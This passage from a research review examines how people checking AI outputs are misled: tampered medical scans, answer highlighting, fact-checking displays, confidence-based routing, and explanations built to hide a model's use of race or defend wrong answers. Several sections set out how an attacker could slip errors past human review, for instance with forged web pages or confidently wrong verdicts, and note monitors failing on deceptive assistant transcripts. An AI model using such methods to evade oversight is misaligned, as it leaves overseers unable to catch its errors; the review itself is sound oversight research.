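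The radiologists in this study knew that they were looking for fakes, and 80% of the images were fake. In a hospital, fakes would be rare. The radiologists wrongly labelled 7.6% of real X-rays as fake. At that rate, if one X-ray in 1,000 were fake and radiologists caught 34% of the fakes, they would raise more than 200 false alarms for every fake they caught, which would give them good reason to stop raising the alarm.

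Radiologists were much better at spotting fakes when they had a real image for comparison. Wang and colleagues took the fakes each radiologist had missed, using only those based on real X-rays, and showed each one next to a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists then picked out the fake about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues note that a matching real image is usually unavailable in practice. A patient's earlier scans might reveal that someone had swapped in another person's image, but they would be less useful against a small edit, because a fake tumour could look like new disease.

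### Checks that do not depend on the radiologist's eye

Software can sometimes detect fakes better than people can. In Tordjman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was 85% accurate at distinguishing real X-rays from those it had generated, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 56% accurate on the same images. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) presents a specialised detector that outperformed human experts on several types of scan.

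This kind of detector can add information that a second diagnosis cannot, because it checks for traces of forgery instead of signs of disease. But the attacker still controls the image and, with access to the detector, could keep altering it until it passed.

Mirsky and colleagues think the best way to detect tampering is for the scanner to sign each scan digitally. The signature is a code that depends on the contents of the file, so it no longer matches if anyone changes the image afterwards, however realistic the change is. The standard file format for medical scans already supported signatures in 2019, but the researchers had never seen a hospital imaging system use them. Tordjman and colleagues also recommend signatures, along with invisible watermarks. A signature only helps if the radiologist's viewing software checks it, and it cannot reveal changes made before the scanner signed the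 image.

### Deciding with the fooled software on screen

None of these studies tested how radiologists diagnose an altered scan when they can also see the output of software that the alteration has fooled. Mirsky and colleagues tested the radiologists and the model separately. Zhou and colleagues did not ask for diagnoses and left the effect of altered images on diagnosis for future work.

A full test would have radiologists read both genuine and altered scans, each with and without the software's output. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) comes close. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first without AI and then with what they were told were AI results, 12 of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. But the X-rays themselves were unaltered, so the radiologists could still check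 the results against an accurate image.

The result would probably depend on how convincing the alteration was. Mirsky's radiologists were right on only 6% of altered scans without software, so wrong advice could hardly have lowered their accuracy. The software would then count as failing gracefully, but almost every patient with an altered scan would still receive the wrong diagnosis.

The software could do more harm when an alteration is good but not perfect. After the warning, the radiologists were right about 40% of the patients with added nodules. If software had marked those nodules as cancer, the radiologists might have dismissed their own doubts. Or they might have discounted the marks, knowing that an attacker could have fooled the software too.

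## Highlighted text for people checking AI answers

Highlighting is one of the simplest aids for people who check written answers from AI models. Highlights save time by directing readers' attention to some passages so they can skim the rest, but they can also direct attention to the wrong place. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez et al., 2019) cites a 1974 study in which students remembered highlighted passages better than the rest of a document, and a 2009 study in which irrelevant highlights impaired reading comprehension.

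Highlights in an AI's answer can also lead readers to think that the marked text supports the conclusion. A highlight may show that a fact in the answer comes from the question, but it doesn't show that the AI reasoned correctly from that fact.

### Students checking highlighted answers

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested a technique called Highlighted Chain of Thought. The AI model first repeats the question with tags around the key facts. It then writes out its reasoning, with matching tags wherever it uses one of those facts, and the interface displays the tagged text in matching colours. The technique improved the models' own accuracy by two to three percentage points on most kinds of task.

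To find out how the highlights affect people, the researchers asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading comprehension questions were correct. Each student judged ten answers, with up to two minutes per answer and no scratch paper. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong, and the errors were natural. Some students, chosen at random, saw the highlights, while the others saw the same answers without them.

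Highlights cut the average time per answer from 62.4 to 47.3 seconds. They raised students' accuracy on correct answers from 78.8% to 84.5%, but lowered it on wrong answers from 72.2% to 54.8%, a relative drop of about 24%.

The highlights made students more willing to accept answers and worse at telling correct ones from wrong ones. Without highlights, students accepted 79% of the correct answers and 28% of the wrong ones, a gap of 51 percentage points. With highlights, they accepted 84% and 45%, a gap of 39 points.

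Some of the wrong answers that students accepted suggest why. One question asked how much money the organiser of a music festival still lacked, given that a youth club would pay a fifth of the cost. The model highlighted the right facts but did not subtract the club's share. Another question asked how many field goals a player had kicked in the last quarter of a football game. The model neither highlighted nor counted one of the three. Anyone who checked only that the highlighted facts matched the question would have found nothing wrong with either answer.

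The evidence that highlights do harm on wrong answers is stronger than the evidence that they help on correct ones. Assuming the two groups were about the same size, a standard test on the published averages suggests that if highlights made no difference, a loss this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. A gain as large as the one on correct answers would occur more than a third of the time.

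The scoring of timeouts may also explain part of both differences. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded that the student had judged the answer incorrect. This raises accuracy on wrong answers and lowers it on correct ones, and it probably affected the group without highlights more often because that group was slower.

The standard deviation of students' accuracy on wrong answers was 30 points with highlights and 22 without. Each student saw only about five wrong answers, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 20 points or slightly more. The extra spread with highlights may mean that the highlights misled some students much more than others.

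### How often the AI must be right

Whether highlights help overall depends on how often the AI is right. In this study, they added 5.66 points of accuracy on correct answers and took away 17.38 points on wrong ones. They therefore break even when the share of correct answers is:

*17.38 / (5.66 + 17.38) = 17.38 / 23.04 ≈ 75%*

If 90% of the AI's answers were correct, students would judge 81.5% of them accurately with highlights and 78.2% without. If only half were correct, they would judge 69.7% accurately with highlights and 75.5% without.

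Nguyen and colleagues made similar estimates for 17 sets of test questions. On average, they expected people to be 3.3 points more accurate with highlights, partly because the technique also makes the AI right more often. But they expected people to be about two points less accurate on a set of questions about spatial relationships, where the models were right only 59% to 72% of the time.

The 75% figure is rough, mainly because the gain on correct answers is very uncertain. If the true gain were twice as large, the break-even point would be about 61%. If there were no gain, highlights would never improve accuracy, however good the AI was. The study used models from 2024. Newer models get far more of these questions right, which favours highlights, but their remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot.

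The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and 900 are correct. With highlights, students would wrongly reject about 51 fewer correct answers, but they would accept about 17 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the highlights do more harm than good even though accuracy rises. That could easily be true when the answer is a medical dose or code that is about to run.

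If an adversary asked only questions of a type that the AI gets wrong 70% of the time, students would be about ten percentage points less accurate with highlights than without them.

For an adversary who needs only one wrong answer approved, the highlights raise the chance of success on each attempt from 28% to 45%, however reliable the AI is on other questions. If three attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 62% to 84%. Mistakes chosen to be convincing would probably succeed more often.

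### Good and bad highlights

Ramírez and colleagues, unlike Nguyen and colleagues, varied the quality of the highlights. They asked online workers to classify texts, for example by deciding whether a scientific abstract described technology for online social interaction. The researchers first judged which highlights would help someone reach the right decision. They then put useful highlights on all, two-thirds, one-third or none of the documents a worker saw. Other workers saw no highlights.

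Good highlights saved time but did not significantly improve accuracy. In a test with more documents per page, most of them with useful highlights, the median time per decision fell by 44%, from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds.

Bad highlights could make workers less accurate. On the question about social technology, workers without highlights had an F1 score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. On documents whose highlights pointed towards the wrong decision, scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.55. These scores probably exaggerate the harm, because F1 also depends on how many documents in a set truly qualify, and the documents with bad highlights may have differed from the rest.

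Workers who classified product reviews were significantly less accurate when highlights were useful a third of the time than in any other condition, including the one where highlights were never useful. They also took longer than workers in that condition. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that workers who saw only useless highlights learned to ignore them.

Doctors in the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, kept following an AI after it had become wrong every time. The results may differ because that AI had started out almost always right, while these highlights were useless from the beginning. An adversary who controlled a highlighting tool would presumably leave it right most of the time.

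The researchers also tried three AI programs that produced highlights automatically. Only 18% to 62% of their highlights were useful, depending on the program and the task. On all three classification tasks, workers had lower F1 scores with each program's highlights than with no highlights. One program searched for a passage that answered the worker's question, and it highlighted a passage even when the document contained no answer.

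### Highlighting the words a model was unsure of

A different approach is to highlight the parts of an answer that are most likely to be wrong. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A low probability for the chosen token means the model could easily have written something else. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a design in which a word with a probability of 30% gets an uncertainty score of 0.7, and higher scores get a darker red.

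Highlighting might fail more gracefully because it shows people where to look for mistakes instead of reassuring them. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had people use an AI search tool to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. For one pair, the tool often gave a wrong figure for cargo space, and only 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right car. In two other groups, which saw numbers with a probability of 50% or less in red, 53% and 58% chose correctly.

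The red numbers prompted people to check. Among those who had asked for the whole comparison in a single query, 15 of 31 with highlights asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without. But the researchers had given the model the true measurements for any later query, whereas a real model might repeat its mistake.

Even with the highlights, people did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. In an earlier experiment with a different model and no highlights, 93% of people using an ordinary search engine chose correctly on a similar question, compared with 47% of those using the AI tool. The share who chose correctly was 49% lower with the AI tool, and highlights that only raise accuracy to the level of guessing would leave most of that loss.

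The benefit was less clear when people could not look up the answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was equally likely to be right or wrong, and then answered again. When wrong advice contradicted their first answer, people rejected it 44% of the time without highlights and 62% with uncertain words highlighted. But with highlights they also followed correct advice less often (52% instead of 66%), although that difference could be due to chance.

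The highlights therefore seem to have made people more sceptical of all advice, but not much better at telling good advice from bad. A one-sentence reminder to verify the advice worked at least as well. People who saw it rejected wrong advice 56% of the time and followed correct advice 71% of the time. People with highlights also gained more confidence when they wrongly followed or rejected advice than when they chose correctly.

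A token can be improbable without being wrong. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), 30 programmers corrected code written by an AI. Highlights on low-probability tokens often fell on correct code, such as the name of a new variable, where many choices would have been fine. The highlights also missed obvious errors, such as a keyword that does not exist in the programming language. Programmers did no better with these highlights than with none.

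Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to change, and programmers finished about 10% faster than with the low-probability highlights. Their code passed 50% of the tests on average, compared with 38% without highlights, though this difference could be due to chance. But the researchers identified these tokens by watching other programmers correct the same code, which would be impossible for new code.

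There is little sign that these highlights made programmers careless about the rest of the code. Programmers with highlights left 87.1% of unmarked tokens unchanged, and the published rates imply that programmers without highlights left about 87% of those same tokens unchanged. Programmers without highlights left only 79.3% of all tokens unchanged, but that figure includes the tokens most in need of correction.

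Even highlights based on human corrections may not help much. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professional translators correct machine translations. Some saw highlights based on the model's uncertainty, some saw highlights from a program trained to detect errors, and others saw highlights on passages that several human translators had changed. None of these highlights made the translators consistently faster than working without them.

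### When the model is confidently wrong

Uncertainty highlighting gives no warning when a model assigns a high probability to a wrong word. Spatharioti and colleagues designed their difficult question so that the model's mistakes usually came with low confidence. If the model had given the wrong number a probability above 50%, one group would have seen it unmarked, and the other would have seen it in green because their version also highlighted high-confidence numbers.

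*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research showing that language models often overstate their confidence, particularly on questions that need specialised knowledge. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes earlier findings that models writing in English are less accurate when they express certainty. These findings mostly concern confidence expressed in words, and token probabilities may be more reliable.

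People may also take the absence of a warning as a sign that the answer is safe. In an experiment reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an AI's plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers worded with certainty. When answers were worded with doubt, people looked up the answer about 90% of the time. In another version, the AI's stated confidence matched its accuracy, and after about 20 rounds people relied on its confident answers 99% of the time. That is sensible with an honest and well-calibrated tool, but it means that people almost never check the confident answers.

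An adversary could get a false figure past the highlighting by planting it in a document. A model that summarises the document will probably assign the figure a high probability, because it is only repeating its source, so the figure would appear unmarked, perhaps next to a true one in red. None of the experiments with uncertainty highlights reported results separately for confident errors, so it is unclear whether people would do worse on them with highlights than with plain text.

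## Evidence, explanations and verdicts for fact-checkers

Besides highlighting text, a fact-checking tool can show users sources to read, an explanation of its reasoning, a verdict on whether a claim is true, or a score for how confident it is. Experiments comparing these displays suggest that people resist a mistaken AI much better when it shows them the sources it found, which leave the judgment to them, than when it shows them its conclusion.

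### Reading sources or reading an explanation

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison in which 80 online workers each judged 20 claims, half of them false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers, so the claims were adversarial. The tool, a 2023 version of ChatGPT, gave correct verdicts on 78% of the claims, but its errors arose naturally.

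The workers were in five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs chosen by a search program. A third group saw ChatGPT's explanation, which was based on the same paragraphs and included a verdict, and a fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The last group saw two explanations side by side, one for the claim and one against it.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
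|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Averaged over all claims, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation and 73% with the passages, compared with 59% unaided. They took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages.

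But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation made 29% fewer correct judgments than they would have alone. Unaided people did no better than guessing on these claims, so people with the explanation did well below chance. The passages did no harm, and the five-point gain with them is too small to mean much, because each person saw only four or five claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

Showing the passages next to the explanation did not solve the problem. People who saw both spent as long on each claim as those who saw only the passages, so they probably read the passages. But they were right on 43% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 54% for people who saw the passages alone.

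Showing people explanations for both sides prevented the harm but also removed much of the benefit when ChatGPT was right. People had to decide which side to believe, and the explanation for the wrong side sometimes included a made-up fact.

When people who saw only the explanation did reject a wrong verdict, their most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself. A newer model's explanations would presumably contradict themselves less often, so its users would have fewer clues that a verdict was wrong.

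### Sending uncertain cases to people

A larger Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), looked at both what to show people and which cases to show them. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that the Gemini chatbot had given to real users. Three trained raters had checked each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects relevant quotes, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that reached that verdict.

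The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers who checked them without the AI were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the workers' majority vote was right more often than the AI (71.3% versus 60.5%).

Jain and colleagues therefore sent those 280 sentences to people and accepted the AI's verdict on the rest. This rule, called confidence-based routing, brought overall accuracy to 89.3%, higher than either the AI or people achieved alone. The gain might be slightly smaller on new material, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on.

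### Which parts of the AI's work to show

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about, even though people were more accurate than the AI on those sentences. They compared ten groups of about 72 workers each. One group worked unaided. Eight saw different combinations of the AI's search results, selected quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence score, and the last saw two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. The researchers warned all nine assisted groups that the information could be misleading.

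Only one display significantly improved overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. It showed the search results and selected quotes, with links to the web pages, but no reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence-only display raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. By the standard used here, the evidence-only display failed gracefully.

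People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were more accurate when the AI was right, at 86%. But their overall accuracy was only 69.8%, which implies that they were right about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong. In those cases, the display reduced their correct judgments by roughly 27%.

Adding the confidence score did not prevent this. The AI's confidence on these sentences was never above 62%, which the display labelled as low, so people were following verdicts marked as doubtful. A verdict shown with only a confidence score also lowered accuracy significantly. A verdict alone lowered it too, but not by enough to rule out chance.

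In a follow-up, offering to double workers' pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right did not help much either. With this offer, unaided workers became more accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong, but workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were still significantly less accurate on those sentences than the unaided workers.

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with the evidence-only display to use majority votes. People reached 84.5% accuracy on the 280 sentences, which raised the combined accuracy of people and AI to 91.3%.

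### How practice changed the results

The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may be partly due to practice, because people who had taken part in earlier experiments could join the last one. In a further round, workers judging individually and without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, their accuracy was 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the earlier comparison.

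The evidence-only display no longer gave these workers a significant advantage. Routing still gave one, with a combined accuracy of 90.3% when people worked unaided and 90.5% when they saw the evidence.

The full display, with the verdict and confidence score, had become harmful overall, lowering accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. One likely reason is that practised workers had less to gain from the AI's correct verdicts, while the wrong ones could still mislead them. An organisation that tests a tool on new staff could therefore approve a display that makes the same staff less accurate a few months later.

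### Checking details that an AI has extracted

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), from the Australian research agency CSIRO, found a similar pattern with planted errors. They had 162 people check details that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. The researchers had asked an AI to write plausible errors, then edited some to match the style of the correct answers.

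A third of the participants could open the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the AI's answer, and the rest saw an AI-written explanation. Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the full article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation, and these differences could be due to chance.

The average again hid a large difference in how often people caught wrong answers. The published rates of accuracy and acceptance imply that they caught about 74% with the full article and 81% with the paragraphs, but only 41% with the explanation. People given the explanation caught about 45% fewer wrong answers than those given the article, yet they were faster than the other groups and just as confident.

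These explanations were one-sided by design, because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, right or wrong. Participants were told that a different AI would check the answer. The model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations in. Participants would probably have caught even fewer errors if every explanation had defended the answer.

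The paragraphs may have worked well because they often contained the correct detail. For example, one planted error gave false figures for how much a rare bird benefited when conservationists fed its predators. The paragraphs that best match an answer with that error are likely to be about the feeding programme, and may well give the true figures. But people with the paragraphs also rejected about 16% of the correct answers, while people with the full article rejected 9%. Three paragraphs may not be enough to confirm an answer that summarises a whole article.

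The three experiments give a rough idea of how often an AI must be right for an explanation with a verdict to beat sources alone. In the study by Si and colleagues, the explanation raised accuracy by 8 points over the passages when the AI was right and lowered it by 19 when the AI was wrong. The explanation therefore helps on average only if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time (19 / (8 + 19)). The same calculation gives about 74% for both the Google DeepMind and CSIRO studies. These figures are approximate, but they are surprisingly close given how different the tasks were.

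Current AI models are right far more often than that on ordinary factual questions, so a company that cares about average accuracy and speed will probably prefer to show verdicts. The argument for showing only sources is stronger when a wrong verdict can do more harm and when someone is trying to cause one.

### Suggested answers and delegated subtasks

Fact-checking may be unusually well suited to this kind of help because there is often a source to read. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on 1,886 questions that ranged from reading comprehension and graduate-level science to spotting deceptive AI assistants.

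Confidence-based routing raised accuracy only slightly, from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was not a reliable way to identify them.

Xu and colleagues then tested two aids on questions where the AI was least confident. One showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and raised average accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

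The researchers see this as a sign of overreliance. But people did no worse than they would have unaided, so the aid failed gracefully in the sense used here. Offering two answers may have limited the harm, since the second was sometimes right when the first was wrong, though participants still tended to settle on the first.

The other aid split each question into subtasks. People answered the subtasks the AI was unsure about, and the AI combined all the answers into a final one. There was no such gap between questions the AI got right and those it got wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because participants did not see the AI's answers, but the interface they describe did show a proposed answer to each subtask. People using the similar aid tested by Shi and colleagues did much worse on questions the model got wrong, so splitting up questions is not a dependable safeguard.

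It was not very useful in this study either. Overall accuracy was 26.3% with the subtasks, slightly below the unaided 28.4%. The worst results came from 17 questions about whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. Unaided people were correct about half the time, but the final answers produced with this aid were never correct. If the assistant had been giving gardening advice, for example, the AI tool produced subtasks about gardening and none about whether the assistant was deceptive.

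This catastrophic failure was unusual because the people answering the subtasks may have answered them well, but the tool had given them the wrong questions. Someone who wanted to hide a problem from human reviewers could try to cause the same failure on purpose.

### When the AI is confidently wrong

Confidence-based routing has the weakness Shi and colleagues warned about, since confident mistakes never reach a person. An attacker could exploit this by making the AI confidently wrong about a sentence. Jain and colleagues did not test this attack. One reason they give for keeping people involved is that people might be harder to fool than AI, but if the attack succeeded, no person would check the sentence.

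Nobody would see the evidence display for such sentences, so its quality would not matter. A person checking them without AI would get some right, but the routing system would get all of them wrong, so 100% of those correct judgments would be lost.

Many ordinary errors already escape human review in this way. The published figures imply that the AI was wrong about 236 of the 1,918 sentences and that only about 111 of these errors were among the 280 sentences sent to people. The system accepted the other 125 or so without review. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5%.

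The researchers' confidence measure could also help an attacker. A high score means that the AI kept reaching the same verdict, not that the verdict was well supported. If an attacker published a false article that ranked highly in search results, the AI might find it in most of the 50 runs and reach the same wrong verdict each time.

Xu and colleagues ran the closest test of this weakness. They had GPT-5-mini judge 306 transcripts of AI assistants, about two-thirds of which involved deception or hidden sabotage. They then used AUROC to check whether the model was more confident when it was right. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

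The best confidence measure scored 0.81 across the wider benchmark, but every measure scored about 0.50 on the deception transcripts. In one set of transcripts, the model was right only 59.4% of the time but was still highly confident. Adjusting the confidence scores cannot fix this, because they contain almost no information about which answers are wrong.

The deceptive assistants in these transcripts were not trying to influence GPT-5-mini's confidence. An attacker who did try might be able to make the model most confident where it was wrong, which would be worse than making its scores uninformative.

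As a simple precaution, people could also check a random sample of the confident verdicts. In the Google DeepMind study, a 5% sample would have added about 82 sentences to the 280 that people already checked. A single attack would still have a 95% chance of avoiding review, but the chance that 50 attacks all avoided it would be about 8%. Random checks are therefore better at revealing a campaign than at stopping one important falsehood. They also depend on the reviewer recognising the error, which would be harder if the attacker had tampered with the evidence too.

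### Selective and forged evidence

An evidence-only display can help people correct an AI only if the evidence is better than the AI's conclusion. Jain and colleagues suggest this may be why their display did no harm, because the quotes may still have been accurate and useful when the verdict was wrong.

Research on automated fact-checkers lends this some support. In one set of tests in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), an AI made 62 errors on claims for which evidence existed, and in 56 of these it had all the evidence it needed. A person who read the same evidence could in principle have corrected the verdict. But when evidence was harder to find, only 20 errors occurred with complete evidence, while 37 involved evidence missing from the collection and 28 involved evidence that the search had failed to retrieve.

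The search program used by Si and colleagues found every sentence needed to check a claim in 81.5% of cases. When it missed some, people who relied on the passages it found were much less accurate. These gaps were accidental. Someone selecting evidence to mislead would leave out whatever was most likely to change the reader's mind, so the harm would probably be greater.

Forged evidence could be even worse, because the reader would have no obvious gap to notice. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) offers some clues about how people would judge it. The researchers gave 208 participants an AI's verdict on each of eight claims, along with two genuine documents they could click to open. The researchers removed the names of the sources.

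Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, but explanations seemed to discourage reading. Of the participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. Participants chose to use the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong, whatever kind of explanation they saw. The study had no unaided group, so it does not show whether the wrong verdicts made people less accurate.

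Without source names, some participants tried to judge credibility from the format, the language and especially the statistics. One wrote that "actual numbers and data from respectable sources" usually led them to side with the AI, although nothing in the documents identified the sources. A forger can easily supply convincing numbers. Participants also used the AI's verdict more often when it reported high certainty (62.6%) than low certainty (46.5%), so a forgery that made the AI more confident could mislead people both directly and by making them more likely to use the AI's verdict.

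None of these experiments gave people forged evidence, so it is unknown whether the evidence-only display would still fail gracefully. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested fabricated evidence, but on AI models. Without fabricated evidence, GPT-5 recognised between 95% and nearly 100% of false claims, depending on their difficulty. After five rounds of it, GPT-5 recognised 63% of the easiest false claims and 25% of the hardest. Two human experts scored how strongly the evidence supported the claims, but their scores don't show whether it would have fooled them.

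This suggests that one forged web page could defeat both safeguards in the Google DeepMind study. It could make the AI confident enough that no person reviewed the claim. If a person did review it, they would read the same forged page, so hiding the AI's verdict would not help them. The tool checked that every quote appeared word for word in its search results, which prevents the AI from inventing quotes but not from quoting a forged page.

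*Attacks by Content* (2025), which treats misleading online content as a security threat to AI agents, recommends gathering several sources and weighing how trustworthy each one is. It also suggests searching databases of earlier fact-checks, because misleading claims often recur. Human reviewers could use the same methods, but earlier fact-checks will not cover a new falsehood, and an attacker can publish it on several sites. Reviewers would at least need to know where each passage came from. The Google DeepMind display linked to the original pages, while Warren and colleagues withheld the sources, and no one has compared the two designs using forged material.

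## AI explanations written to mislead

The explanations that misled fact-checkers mostly came from models that were mistaken. Someone can also deliberately write a misleading explanation, either to make a bad model look acceptable or to defend a wrong answer.

### How an explanation can match a model and hide its reasons

Many prediction models are too complicated for people to read. Researchers often explain such a model with a simpler set of rules that makes nearly the same predictions, and they judge the rules by their fidelity:

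*fidelity = share of cases in which the explanation and the model make the same prediction*

High fidelity means that the rules' outputs match the model's, but the rules may not reveal how the model works. Suppose a town has two ethnic groups, one living entirely north of a river and the other entirely south. A model that rejects loan applications by ethnicity and a rule that rejects them by address will make the same prediction for every applicant. The rule has 100% fidelity but doesn't reveal that the model uses ethnicity.

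Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead in this way. They also showed that the overlap between the two facts need not be perfect. Suppose overseers would reject a model that uses certain facts, such as race. Let *L* be the share of cases in which the best possible explanation disagrees with the model. Let *r* be the share in which the model disagrees with the best substitute that does without the forbidden facts, and let *a* be the extra disagreement that comes from explaining this substitute without mentioning them. Then some explanation never mentions the forbidden facts and disagrees with the model in at most this share of cases:

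*L + 2r + a*

If *L* and *r* are both 1% and *a* is 0.5%, that explanation has a fidelity of at least 96.5%. The value of *r* is small when other facts reveal the forbidden ones, as an address can reveal a person's race.

### Law students judging a bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this on bail decisions, in which an American judge decides whether a defendant must wait in jail for trial. They recruited 47 law students who knew at least something about these decisions. The students said which of 37 facts about defendants a model should use to predict whether someone would flee or commit another crime. They most often ruled out race and gender, and most wanted the model to use past jail time and missed court dates.

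The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. It was simple enough to read, so the researchers could find out what students thought of the model itself. They showed 41 of the students either the model or one of three explanations, each with a fidelity of 97% to 99%, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

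Only 9.1% of the students who saw the model itself would trust it, compared with 10% of those who saw an explanation that mentioned race and gender. Trust was 70% with an explanation that omitted race and gender, and 88% with one that omitted them and mentioned time in jail and missed court dates. Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but a difference between 9% and 88% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

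If rejecting the model was the right judgment, the most misleading explanation reduced correct judgments by about 87% compared with letting students read the whole model. Real overseers can rarely read the whole model, and students who knew nothing about it might also have been willing to deploy it. The 87% therefore measures how much the explanation concealed, and it may overstate how much worse the explanation was than no explanation.

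All the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Most of those who saw no mention of race or gender trusted the model anyway, and their written reasons suggest they had mainly looked for those two attributes.

Six other students could explore different explanations, for example by asking how the model made predictions for defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, and the tool answered their questions accurately, which an attacker's tool might not. Comparing the model's predictions for different groups directly would be a more dependable check, because a misleading explanation does not change the predictions.

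### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

The bail explanations were short lists of rules, but language models can now write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, right or wrong. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested how people respond to such explanations. They recruited 205 people online and from a US university, and showed each person an AI's answers to 40 multiple-choice questions. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong, and each came with an explanation supporting it. The researchers planted the wrong answers and used explanations meant to persuade, but did not adapt the explanations to how participants reacted.

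Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave a reason for each rating. Fan and colleagues summarise the harm with a measure they call the trust miscalibration gap:

*trust miscalibration gap = average trust with the misleading explanation − average trust with the honest explanation*

The misleading explanations always came with wrong answers, so people who can tell right answers from wrong ones should have a large negative gap. A gap of zero means they trust both equally, and a positive gap means they trust the wrong answers more.

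In about 65% of the ratings, participants said they had relied on the explanation. Their average trust in these cases was nearly the same for wrong answers (4.53) and right ones (4.59). When participants said they had relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. When ratings reflected a general attitude to AI, trust was about 4 whether the answer was right or wrong.

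Participants' trust fell by only about 0.2 points over the 40 questions, even though three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

### Where people resisted

These averages combine very different results for easy, medium and hard questions. On easy questions, participants trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.69 against 4.98). On medium questions, the published estimates imply that they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.79 against 4.88). On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more (4.73 against 4.53).

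The results also varied by subject:

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

Trust in right answers was similar across subjects, but trust in wrong answers was more than a point lower in mathematics, law and history than in medicine and business. Fan and colleagues suggest that people could check the reasoning or use their own knowledge in the first three subjects, whereas false claims about medicine or business can sound authoritative. That is plausible, but the wrong options may also have been more tempting in some subjects than in others. The participants were members of the public, and doctors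 might have been harder to mislead about medicine.

### What the trust ratings leave open

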